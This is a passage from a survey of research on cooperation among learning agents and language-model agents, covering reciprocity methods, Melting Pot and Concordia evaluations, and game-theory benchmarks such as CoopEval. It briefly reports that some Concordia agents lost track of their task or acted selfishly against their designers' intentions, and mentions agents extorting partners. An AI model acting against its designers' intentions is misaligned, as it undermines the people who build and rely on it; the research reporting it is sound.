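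The same analysis explains why two LOLA agents cooperate if each looks only a few of its partner's learning steps ahead, but do badly if each looks many steps ahead. The partner that each agent imagines stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper, for a few steps, but over many steps it turns into a compliant learner. Agents that look that far ahead therefore try to extort each other, and neither gives in.

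Duque and colleagues simplified the calculation in another way. They assume that a partner seeks its own reward and favours actions in proportion to how well they pay, on an exponential scale. From this they derive advantage alignment, a rule that uses the "advantage" of a move, meaning how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average from the same position. When agent A updates its policy, it gives each move the weight

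A's advantage now + λ × (A's past advantages, discounted and summed) × B's advantage now,

where λ sets the strength of the second part. Suppose B has sent clean datasets so far. The sum in brackets is then positive, and moves that benefit B gain weight. If B has been cheating, the sum is negative, and moves that harm B gain weight. The rule thus builds direct reciprocity into the learning itself, and agents trained with it in 16-round games came close to tit-for-tat. They do need an estimate of the partner's advantages, which the method learns from the partner's rewards. For dealings with strangers, this replaces one demanding requirement, knowing the partner's parameters, with a milder one, knowing what the partner wants.

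### Training against varied partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* argues that most of this machinery is unnecessary. Sequence models, the class of networks that includes language models, can adapt to earlier events in an episode while their parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. An agent that must deal with many kinds of partners, without being told which kind it faces, has to infer this from the partner's moves and adjust before the episode ends. It then behaves like an independent learner within the episode. The paper claims that this makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, that other agents learn to exploit the vulnerability as training changes their parameters, and that mutual extortion then turns into cooperation as before. The same agent is both the quick learner within an episode and the slower shaper across episodes.

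The test was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed partner. A fixed partner had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. Cooperation is seldom the best response to such partners. For instance, among those that react only to the agent's last move, only one in eight has a probability of cooperating that is more than 1/2 higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Playing against fixed partners therefore mainly teaches an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

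The researchers put two training methods through the same test. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and the other was predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they devised. PPI trains a network to predict the coming actions, observations and rewards, starting with 200,000 games between random fixed partners. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action that does better in the simulation. The researchers then retrain the network on all games so far and repeat the cycle 30 times, adding 20,000 games each time.

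With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other across ten training runs. When the researchers removed the fixed partners, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed partners but told each agent at the start whom it faced, by giving it either a fixed partner's exact probabilities or a marker for another learning agent. This second result is more informative. An agent that recognises another learner from a marker can keep a set response for it, and presumably doesn't need to adapt to what that partner does. The first comparison isolates the effect of the fixed partners less well for PPI, because the researchers also replaced the games between fixed partners in its initial training data with random moves.

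To check the causal chain, they also ran its steps separately:

1. An agent trained only against fixed partners learned to identify each one and settle on the best reply within an episode.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. In the payoffs of the dataset swap (theirs are 1 point lower), the extortionist earned about 1.9 points a round with PPI and about 2.25 with A2C.
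3. Two extortionists then trained against each other. Both moved towards cooperation, first within episodes and then in their lasting policies.

In the second step, the new A2C agent scored more than the 2 points that mutual cooperation earns, which left its victim with at most 1.5. The new PPI agent did not, so the evidence for extortion there is that it took the larger share of the points. The researchers suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better exploiter. The new A2C agent's play was irregular, more like a complicated trick than a steady policy of extortion.

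The third step is also less reliable with A2C. Over five runs, pairs of extortionists at first learned to cooperate, but some later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. This did not happen with the full mixture of partners.

Records from early in the mixed training fit the proposed account. Agents tried to extort their partner at the start of an episode, and cooperation between learning agents then rose. They mostly defected against fixed partners that did not play something like tit-for-tat. These agents are therefore opportunists in the sense used here, since they cooperate with partners that make cooperation rewarding and exploit those that don't.

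The 100-round limit matters less than the theory of a known last round suggests. The researchers consider it long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game had no end, and a PPI agent looks only 15 rounds ahead anyway. A larger reservation is that the learning agents that cooperated had trained with each other. Although they received no label for their partner, they were not strangers, because they had shaped one another's policies over many thousands of games.

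### Giving agents a dislike of inequality

Instead of waiting for reciprocity to emerge, designers can change what an agent wants. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For two agents with rewards r (one's own) and r′ (the partner's), the agent maximises

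U = r − α·max(r′ − r, 0) − β·max(r − r′, 0).

The second term penalizes an agent for getting less reward than the other agent, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy, and the third penalizes it for getting more, which they liken to guilt. With more than two agents, each penalty is an average over all the others.

In the dataset swap, guilt lowers the value of cheating a cooperator from 3 points to 3 − 3β. If β exceeds 1/3, this is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt for an agent with guilt and no envy. At β = 1/2, such an agent does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is above 2/3.

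Hughes and colleagues tested both guilt and envy in groups of five agents, using two games where agents gather apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the group picks an area bare. Agents with neither guilt nor envy did poorly in both games. Guilt solved the problem in Cleanup, where two agents regularly did the cleaning if all five had it. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent was enough to make the group's picking sustainable, because it imposed heavy point fines on agents that took too much.

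The penalty for inequality helped partly because it arrives almost at once. The damage from overpicking or neglected cleaning appears long after the act, and ordinary agents have difficulty connecting the two. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. Each agent computed the penalty from a running total of every other agent's recent rewards, but a buyer's agent cannot see what a seller earns.

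Guilt also leaves an agent vulnerable to selfish partners, because it changes only that agent's own payoffs. In the dataset swap, a selfish partner still gets one more point by defecting, whatever the agent does. An agent trained among guilty partners learns to expect cooperation and so cooperates with a selfish newcomer, who gets 3 points while the agent gets none. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since guilt worked in Cleanup only if most of the group shared it. Adding envy makes an agent warier, but also slower to trust. With α = 1 and β = 1/2, it cooperates only if it thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is above 8/9.

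Duque and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in a game where two agents divide items that they value differently. Agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate against selfish agents, which took advantage of them. Agents trained with advantage alignment also cooperated with each other, but a partner that always claimed everything could not exploit them.

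## Does cooperation learned in training carry over to new partners?

Most of the agents described so far were scored with partners from their own training run. A high score in this setting shows that the agents have adapted to one another, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat anyone else. Agents that train together for millions of games develop habits that a stranger does not share, and they learn to trust partners that have always been reliable.

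These habits can be arbitrary. In the file-format problem from earlier, each agent scores 2 if their formats match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher trains four pairs of agents separately, and two pairs settle on one format and two on the other. Every agent scores 2 with its training partner. If the researcher then matches agents from different runs, only two of the six possible combinations of runs agree on a format, and the average score falls to 0.67, below the average of 1 that agents would get by each tossing a coin to choose a format.

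### Self-play and cross-play

An agent's self-play score is what it earns with partners from its own training run, and its cross-play score is what it earns with partners from elsewhere. In a social dilemma, the two can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose three training runs on the dataset swap produce agents that always cooperate, agents that play tit-for-tat and agents that always defect. The researcher matches each type with the other two for ten rounds. The average points per round are:

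| | Self-play | Cross-play | Partners' score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 1.45 | 1.6 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 2.1 | 0.45 |

Self-play cannot distinguish agents that always cooperate from those that play tit-for-tat, because both cooperate in every round when no partner defects. In cross-play, tit-for-tat does better than always cooperating because it loses only the first round to a defector. But defectors score highest, mainly because they earn 3 points a round from the agents that always cooperate. If nearly all the other runs had produced tit-for-tat, defectors would have averaged about 1.2 points a round and tit-for-tat players about 2. A cross-play score therefore depends heavily on which partners the researcher chooses, and a high score does not prove that an agent cooperates.

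### The Melting Pot protocol

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, set out a standard test with unfamiliar partners. Researchers in image recognition judge a program on pictures that it did not see in training, and Melting Pot applies the same principle to the other players in a game. Building a new test world takes about as much work as designing a computer game, but replacing the players in an existing world also gives an agent a new problem to solve. The procedure has five steps:

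1. The designers of the test supply a substrate, which is the game world without its inhabitants: the map, the objects and the rules.
2. A developer trains a group of agents in that substrate, by any method. These are the focal agents.
3. The designers separately train a background population of other agents, which they call bots. The focal agents never meet them in training.
4. The designers put focal agents and bots into the substrate together. This combination is a scenario. The focal agents can react to what they see, but their parameters no longer change.
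5. The score is the average reward of the focal agents. The bots' rewards do not count.

In resident scenarios, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether their cooperation survives a minority of newcomers. In visitor scenarios, the bots are the majority, and often a single focal agent has to work out and adapt to the local customs. In a third kind, every player is a copy of the same focal agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to one faced by a self-driving car manufacturer, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be rare on the road or the majority.

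*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the original Melting Pot from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios.

### One scenario family: cleaning the river

One of the substrates is Clean Up, a seven-player version of the apple-picking and river-cleaning game in which Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy. The table gives the average reward per focal agent trained with V-MPO, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm, in the 2021 experiments. The self-interested agents learned from their own rewards, while the prosocial agents learned from the whole group's average reward.

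| Players | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Seven focal agents from one training run | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Three focal visitors, four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Four focal residents, three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Six focal residents, one bot that cleans if another agent does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Seven copies of one focal agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

When most of the bots clean, a visiting agent does best by only eating, because the bots are already doing the work. The self-interested agents therefore scored well here without contributing anything, although they earned nothing when placed with each other.

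The scenario with three free riders tests whether the other four agents keep cleaning when nearly half the group never helps. The prosocial agents earned 15% of their self-play score. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the free riders also ate apples. With the bot that returns cooperation, at least one of the prosocial agents had to be cleaning at all times, and they earned more than in self-play.

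The fall to 13.5 with seven copies probably reflects a division of labour. A group does well in training if some agents always clean and others always eat, but seven copies of an eater leave the river dirty, and seven copies of a cleaner hardly eat. Specialisation is also a risk in the resident scenarios, because the designers draw each focal agent at random and may draw no cleaner.

Two other scenarios use bots that switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps. If the bots eat first, a focal agent that plays something like grim trigger will mistake them for defectors and stop cleaning for good, just before the bots start to clean. The prosocial V-MPO agents averaged 185.1 when the bots cleaned first and 159.3 when they ate first.

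Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per substrate, so small differences between these numbers mean little. However, in Clean Up self-play, the other two algorithms they tried also earned nothing when self-interested and earned something when prosocial.

### Prosocial training and exploitation

Rewarding agents for the group's success thus helped in Clean Up. Across the whole suite, though, prosocial agents scored lower than self-interested ones. The prisoner's dilemma substrate shows why. Eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" items, and when two of them interact, the items they hold determine their moves. The rewards below are for OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several players:

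| Players | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Eight focal agents from one training run | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Six focal residents, two defecting bots | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| One focal visitor, seven cooperating bots | 28.2 | 5.5 |

The prosocial agents earned three times as much among themselves as the self-interested ones did. Two defectors were enough to eliminate this advantage, even though each player had its own colour and the six residents could have dealt only with one another. The other two algorithms showed the same pattern.

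Leibo and colleagues describe a similar failure in two coordination games, one of them a stag hunt. A prosocial OPRE agent visiting a population of hare hunters earned 2.4, compared with 1.3 for random play and 26.4 for a self-interested OPRE agent. They explain that prosocial agents learn only how to cooperate in training, so defectors can exploit them later, as Duque and colleagues also found.

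Exploitation cannot fully explain the prosocial visitor's poor results, because the visitor also did badly among seven cooperators, where almost nobody defected. It may have relied on ways of finding and approaching partners that only its own group shared. It may also have learned too little about earning rewards for itself, since in training it received the group's average reward regardless of which agents earned it.

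The unfamiliar bots did earn more on average with prosocial agents than with self-interested ones, but the main score doesn't include the bots' earnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, that score even rewards harm, since a lone visitor scores best by defecting against the seven cooperators. A developer who wanted agents that treat others well would also have to look at the bots' earnings, which Leibo and colleagues propose as a secondary measure.

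In the larger 2022 version, prosocial agents again did worse overall and better in Clean Up, but they also did best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two games about shared apple orchards. Agapiou and colleagues had changed the algorithms, the bots and some of the games, so it's unclear what reversed the earlier result. They conclude that an agent would have to balance self-interest and concern for others according to the situation, which none of their agents did across the suite.

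Agapiou and colleagues also warn that their summary scores can mislead. In each scenario, scores run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. The worst is usually an agent that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a self-interested agent trained directly against the scenario's bots. In Clean Up with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the other agents' scores look artificially high. In Coins, a relative of the Coin Game used to test LOLA, random play loses so many points that every trained agent appears successful, although none learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of skilled bots.

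### The contest and later training methods

In 2023, researchers opened the problem to other teams through the contest described in *Melting Pot Contest*. The contest asked for agents that could adapt their cooperative skills to new partners, and again ranked entries by the focal agents' average reward. That average alone could not distinguish an entry that created gains for everyone from one that exploited generous bots. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the focal and background agents' rewards for the top 12 teams, and cites the comparison as support for using other measures as well. *Beyond the high score* (2025) therefore used the contest scores to estimate a profile of each entry's abilities related to cooperation.

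Some developers have tried to prepare agents for strangers by training them with varied partners, which also produced reciprocity in the experiments on in-context learning. *RPM* (2022) stores policies from different stages of training, ranked by reward, and brings them back as partners. Wang, Jin and colleagues also keep a pool of varied policies in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025). Their agent looks up records of how other players behaved and adjusts its own policy network accordingly. Both teams report that their methods beat earlier ones in Melting Pot with unfamiliar partners.

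Some Melting Pot results do not involve strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, reports better scores for agents that communicate, but these are self-play scores, because its developers trained and tested the agents only in the original games and left out the scenarios with bots.

### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied the same idea to agents built on language models. It tested agents' ability to achieve their own goals in ways that also benefit society, with many kinds of partner and in many settings (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Contest*). Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

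Concordia's worlds consist of text. Agents say in words what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. The contest had five substrates:

- **Reality show:** contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.
- **Pub coordination:** friends with different tastes try to end up at the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
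- **Labour action:** workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning in the meantime.
- **State formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by using a better one. Teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could store memories, do calculations or decide what to ask the model. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers scored their agents on 14 others, with new settings and unfamiliar partners. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. Most of the partners were open to cooperation,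 but some were not, so always cooperating would have lowered an agent's score.

The organisers rescaled the points in each scenario so that 0 was the lowest possible result and 1 the highest. This avoids Melting Pot's difficulty with weak exploiters, because the rules of the game determine the lowest and highest scores. The average score was 0.426. In one scenario the agents came close to 0.9, but in most they stayed below 0.5. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers call the "rational agent". Most of the others did about as well or significantly worse.

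Before the contest, the organisers labelled each substrate with the abilities they thought it would require. Smith and colleagues estimate that requiring any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Persuasion was also the main ability separating the best agents from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

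It is hard to separate so many abilities with only five substrates. Every substrate except haggling has the persuasion label, so a low persuasion score could just mean that haggling was easier for some other reason. Likewise, only the reality show has the label for following conventions, and only the pub game has the label for coordination.

Smith and colleagues compared the agents' code with their behavior and found that some agents lost track of their task or acted selfishly against their designers' intentions. The researchers often attribute this to the language model. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and developers now have far more capable ones, so the average of 0.426 is weak evidence of how current agents would perform. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. Smith and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect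 agents tuned too closely to the practice scenarios, rather than a limit on how well language models can cooperate. Such a drop should still concern anyone deploying an agent, because the agent's developers would have seen only the higher scores.

### Who designs the strangers?

The focal agents in these tests have never met their partners, but the designers choose how those partners behave. For Melting Pot, they pick rewards that should produce the behaviour they want, train a bot on them, and reject it if it behaves differently. For more complicated conduct, they train several simple behaviours and write a short program that switches between them, which is how they made the bot that cleans only when others are cleaning. The main objection to this method is that it can only produce partners that the designers have thought of and know how to build, so an agent could pass by handling only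 the kinds of stranger that one laboratory imagined.

In one of the orchard games of Leibo and colleagues, each walled orchard has two entrances, so two agents have to trust each other to guard one entrance each and not to pick too many apples. The researchers wanted bots that would be trustworthy partners, but they knew from earlier work that the algorithms of the time had difficulty learning such trust, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the orchard. Each bot learned only to stay on its side of the line, but it looked trustworthy to its partner because it guarded its own entrance and left the other half of the apples alone.

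Melting Pot is meant to address the broader problem by adding more unfamiliar partners over time. Anyone can contribute scenarios, and better learning algorithms can produce more capable bots for later versions. These additions make it harder to pass by luck, and outside contributors would bring in partners that the original designers had not imagined. But adding partners doesn't establish how common each kind is outside the test, and the example of the three training runs shows how much an agent's score can depend on that. Because the scenarios are public, the test also relies on developers not to train against the bots.

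The Concordia contest went further by using entrants as unfamiliar partners for one another. After the first round of scoring, the best agents played each other to decide the winner. This resembles the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which researchers submitted strategies without knowing what the others would send. But all the Concordia agents ran on Gemma 2, so even agents from rival teams shared the tendencies of a single model. The purchasing agent from earlier may have to deal with a seller's agent built on a different model, or with a person. Leibo and colleagues count people among the unfamiliar partners that agents should be able to handle, but every partner in their experiments was a program.

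## How do language-model agents treat a partner they have just met?

A low score in the Concordia contest could come from selfishness, poor negotiating or a model that lost track of the story. Games with a payoff table are easier to interpret because researchers can see how the model treats its partner and how much either of them loses as a result.

### Early results

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play the prisoner's dilemma with one another and with simple programs. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. In each round, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and its partner got nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4 opened by cooperating, and it cooperated in all ten rounds with partners that never defected, including a copy of itself. When one of the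 programs defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 defected in every round after the first.

When a partner defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, as an agent playing grim trigger would. It did so even when the researchers relabelled the moves, changed the cover story or made the game longer. But defecting also earned it more points, 90 instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating again from the second round, so we cannot tell from this game whether GPT-4 was refusing to forgive or exploiting a generous partner. When the researchers told GPT-4 beforehand that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. When they said instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

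GPT-4 coordinated poorly in a game where both players gain by making the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often take turns in such games. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model more cooperative. They first tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game, where four players can contribute to a shared pool that is then doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in only 33 when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than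 half. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring its own interest, so the steps were not always neutral about which goal to pursue.

Li and Shirado then compared models sold with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
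|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 95 | 16 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 3 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

The version with built-in reasoning cooperated less often in all four pairs, but the difference ranged from 3 to 93 trials. Claude still cooperated almost every time with reasoning on, and DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time despite having no built-in reasoning. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because Anthropic's reasoning is a setting of the same model, whereas o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When a player had cheated someone else, o1 paid to punish it in 59 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 98, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its counterpart.

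Finally, Li and Shirado had groups of four agents, using GPT-4o, o1 or both, play ten rounds of the public goods game. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points and all-o1 groups averaged 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on and o1 contributed more, but the overall contribution rate fell from about 58% to below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in the same group, yet groups with more o1 agents earned less, so choosing which model to deploy can also be a social dilemma.

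### Newer models in a single round

Reasoning no longer seems to determine whether a model cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect in single-round dilemmas whether or not they reason first. Their benchmark, CoopEval, covers six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and labelled the moves A0 and A1 to avoid revealing which game it was. Each model gave a probability for each move, and a program then drew a move using those probabilities.

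The models played the dataset swap, the three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead. The same reasoning applies at 4 and at 3, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

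Every model played itself and every other model in every role, and the public goods game covered every combination of three. Three runs of each combination produced more than 50,000 decisions. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the dataset swap, the average score is also the rate of cooperation.

The average score was 0.072. Most models defected every time, including Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, and it contributed in about a fifth of its decisions in the public goods game. The researchers speculate that newer models cooperate less because developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced. The wording of the task probably matters too, since GPT-4o cooperated far more in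 Li and Shirado's experiment, in 95 of 100 trials.

### Four changes to the rules

CoopEval's main purpose is to test whether different rules can get selfish models to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues call such a change a cooperation mechanism. It leaves the original moves available and adds no points to the game. They tested four kinds:

- **Repetition:** an agent plays the same partner again and again. Both see the last three rounds, and they know that each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another.
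- **Reputation:** an agent gets a random new partner every round and sees that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, it also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of their partners.
- **Mediation:** an agent can choose its own move or delegate it to a mediator, a program that acts according to how many players have delegated.
- **Contracts:** agents can agree that certain moves carry a payment to or from the other players. The contract applies only if everyone signs it.

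A contract could solve the dataset swap with a payment of 1.5 points from any agent that defects to its partner. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now yields half a point more than defecting whatever the partner does, so it is now the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 would work, because defecting gains exactly 1 in the original game, but CoopEval allowed only whole numbers, so a model would have to set a payment of at least 2. If both agents cooperate, neither pays. The contract works only if someone can establish that a dataset was worthless and collect the payment. In CoopEval, the program that runs the game does this automatically.

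A mediator can solve the same game without moving any points. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The agent's own payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Agent delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that delegates to the mediator never does worse than one that defects, and it does better if its partner also delegates, so it doesn't need to trust its partner. When only one agent delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf, which harms a partner who cooperates without delegating. If the mediator cooperated instead, delegating would be no different from cooperating and would offer no protection.

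Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can sustain the payoffs of any outcome that every player strictly prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the game. The mechanisms do this in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its strategy at any point, even after another player has deviated. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the continuation probability must be high enough. The proof for each mechanism uses a form of grim trigger, in which players aim for the better outcome but switch to the Nash equilibrium if someone cheats or the group fails to adopt the right mediator or contract.

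The theorem assumes that agents can see the whole history, but in the experiments they saw only three rounds. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case and for the simpler version of reputation. Cooperation can still be a Nash equilibrium, but the players may not find it worthwhile to carry out the threats that support it. The threatened losses are large enough to deter cheating. In the dataset swap, cheating gains 1 point now and costs at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952 points over the next three rounds. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

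### Which mechanisms worked

Under the theorem, the mechanisms are about equally good, but the models did much better with some than with others. The table gives the scores by game, again averaged over all six models.

| | Dataset swap | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
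| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of games. Repetition came close to contracts in the dataset swap and beat them in the trust game, but fell behind in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. In both of those games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before any other player had defected. In the public goods game, an agent cannot punish a free rider without also hurting the other contributor, whereas under a contract only the player that defects pays.

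The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, everyone voted, and the proposal with the most approvals took effect. In the dataset swap and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding whatever the others did, and sometimes better. One sound proposal was often enough, since the other models usually voted for it.

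Contracts did better than mediation partly because the weaker models made poor use of mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best move but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

An agreement can raise the total payoff but divide it so unequally that one party ends up worse off than before. Across the four games, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Claude's score in that game varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

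Three runs are too few to determine which of two models is better in a particular game, as the researchers acknowledge. The averages over many combinations are more reliable, and the gap between 0.072 and 0.801 is too large to be due to chance.

### Why rematching did so much worse than repetition

In the dataset swap, the rate of cooperation fell from 77% with a fixed partner to 41% with new ones. The theory set out earlier predicts only a small drop, because agents could see every partner's recent moves and the continuation probability of 0.8 is well above the threshold of 1/2.

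One reason is that under image scoring, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector damages its own record. In CoopEval, models defected between 80% and 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so an agent that punished one partner was likely to face defection from the next. With a fixed partner, retaliation doesn't affect how other agents treat the punisher.

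The models cooperated even less when they had the fuller records, which show whom an agent defected against, even though the theorem's proof relies on those records to apply a standing rule. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states the new payoffs outright, while a record requires the model to infer a partner's next move from its past behavior. When playing with new partners, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of their explanations, more than under any other mechanism.

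Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. This comparison may understate how much a good record increased trust, because only the first round has partners without a record, and cooperation may have declined over time for other reasons. Still, the models never gave reciprocity as a reason when partners were rematched, although they occasionally did with a fixed partner.

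When Tewolde and colleagues raised the continuation probability in the dataset swap from 0.7 to 0.9, cooperation under the simpler version of reputation fell from 54% to 32%. This seems to contradict the theory, which predicts that a longer future makes agents more careful of their records. The scoring method may explain part of the drop. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each one by the chance that the game would have lasted that long, so a higher continuation probability gives more weight to late rounds. If cooperation declined during the game, the score would fall even if the models ignored the probability.

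Records worked well in the stag hunt, which the researchers included as a check. Agents that saw their new partners' records averaged 4.96 points out of 5, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and 4.33 with contracts. A record only has to help an agent predict its partner's move in the stag hunt, but in a dilemma it must also deter the agent from cheating. The models seem to have been much worse at taking into account how cheating would affect their own records.

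These results cover only one way of keeping records, in which histories were accurate and there was no gossip and no newcomers under false names. The agents also had no way to agree on how to judge a refusal. Tewolde treats the ranking as a starting point because CoopEval tried only one or two versions of each mechanism. The good results for contracts and mediators also call for caution, since they may be partly due to the voting procedure.

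### When better-earning models spread

In practice, people would probably stop using models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics. Each of the six models starts with an equal share of the population, and over 1,000 steps its share grows when it earns more than the average in the current mix and shrinks when it earns less.

Without a mechanism, this process removed what little cooperation there was. GPT-4o lost ground because the others exploited it, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With a mechanism, the process instead raised the score, to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts. The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because it requires each model's earnings against each particular combination of others, and rematching keeps changing the combination.

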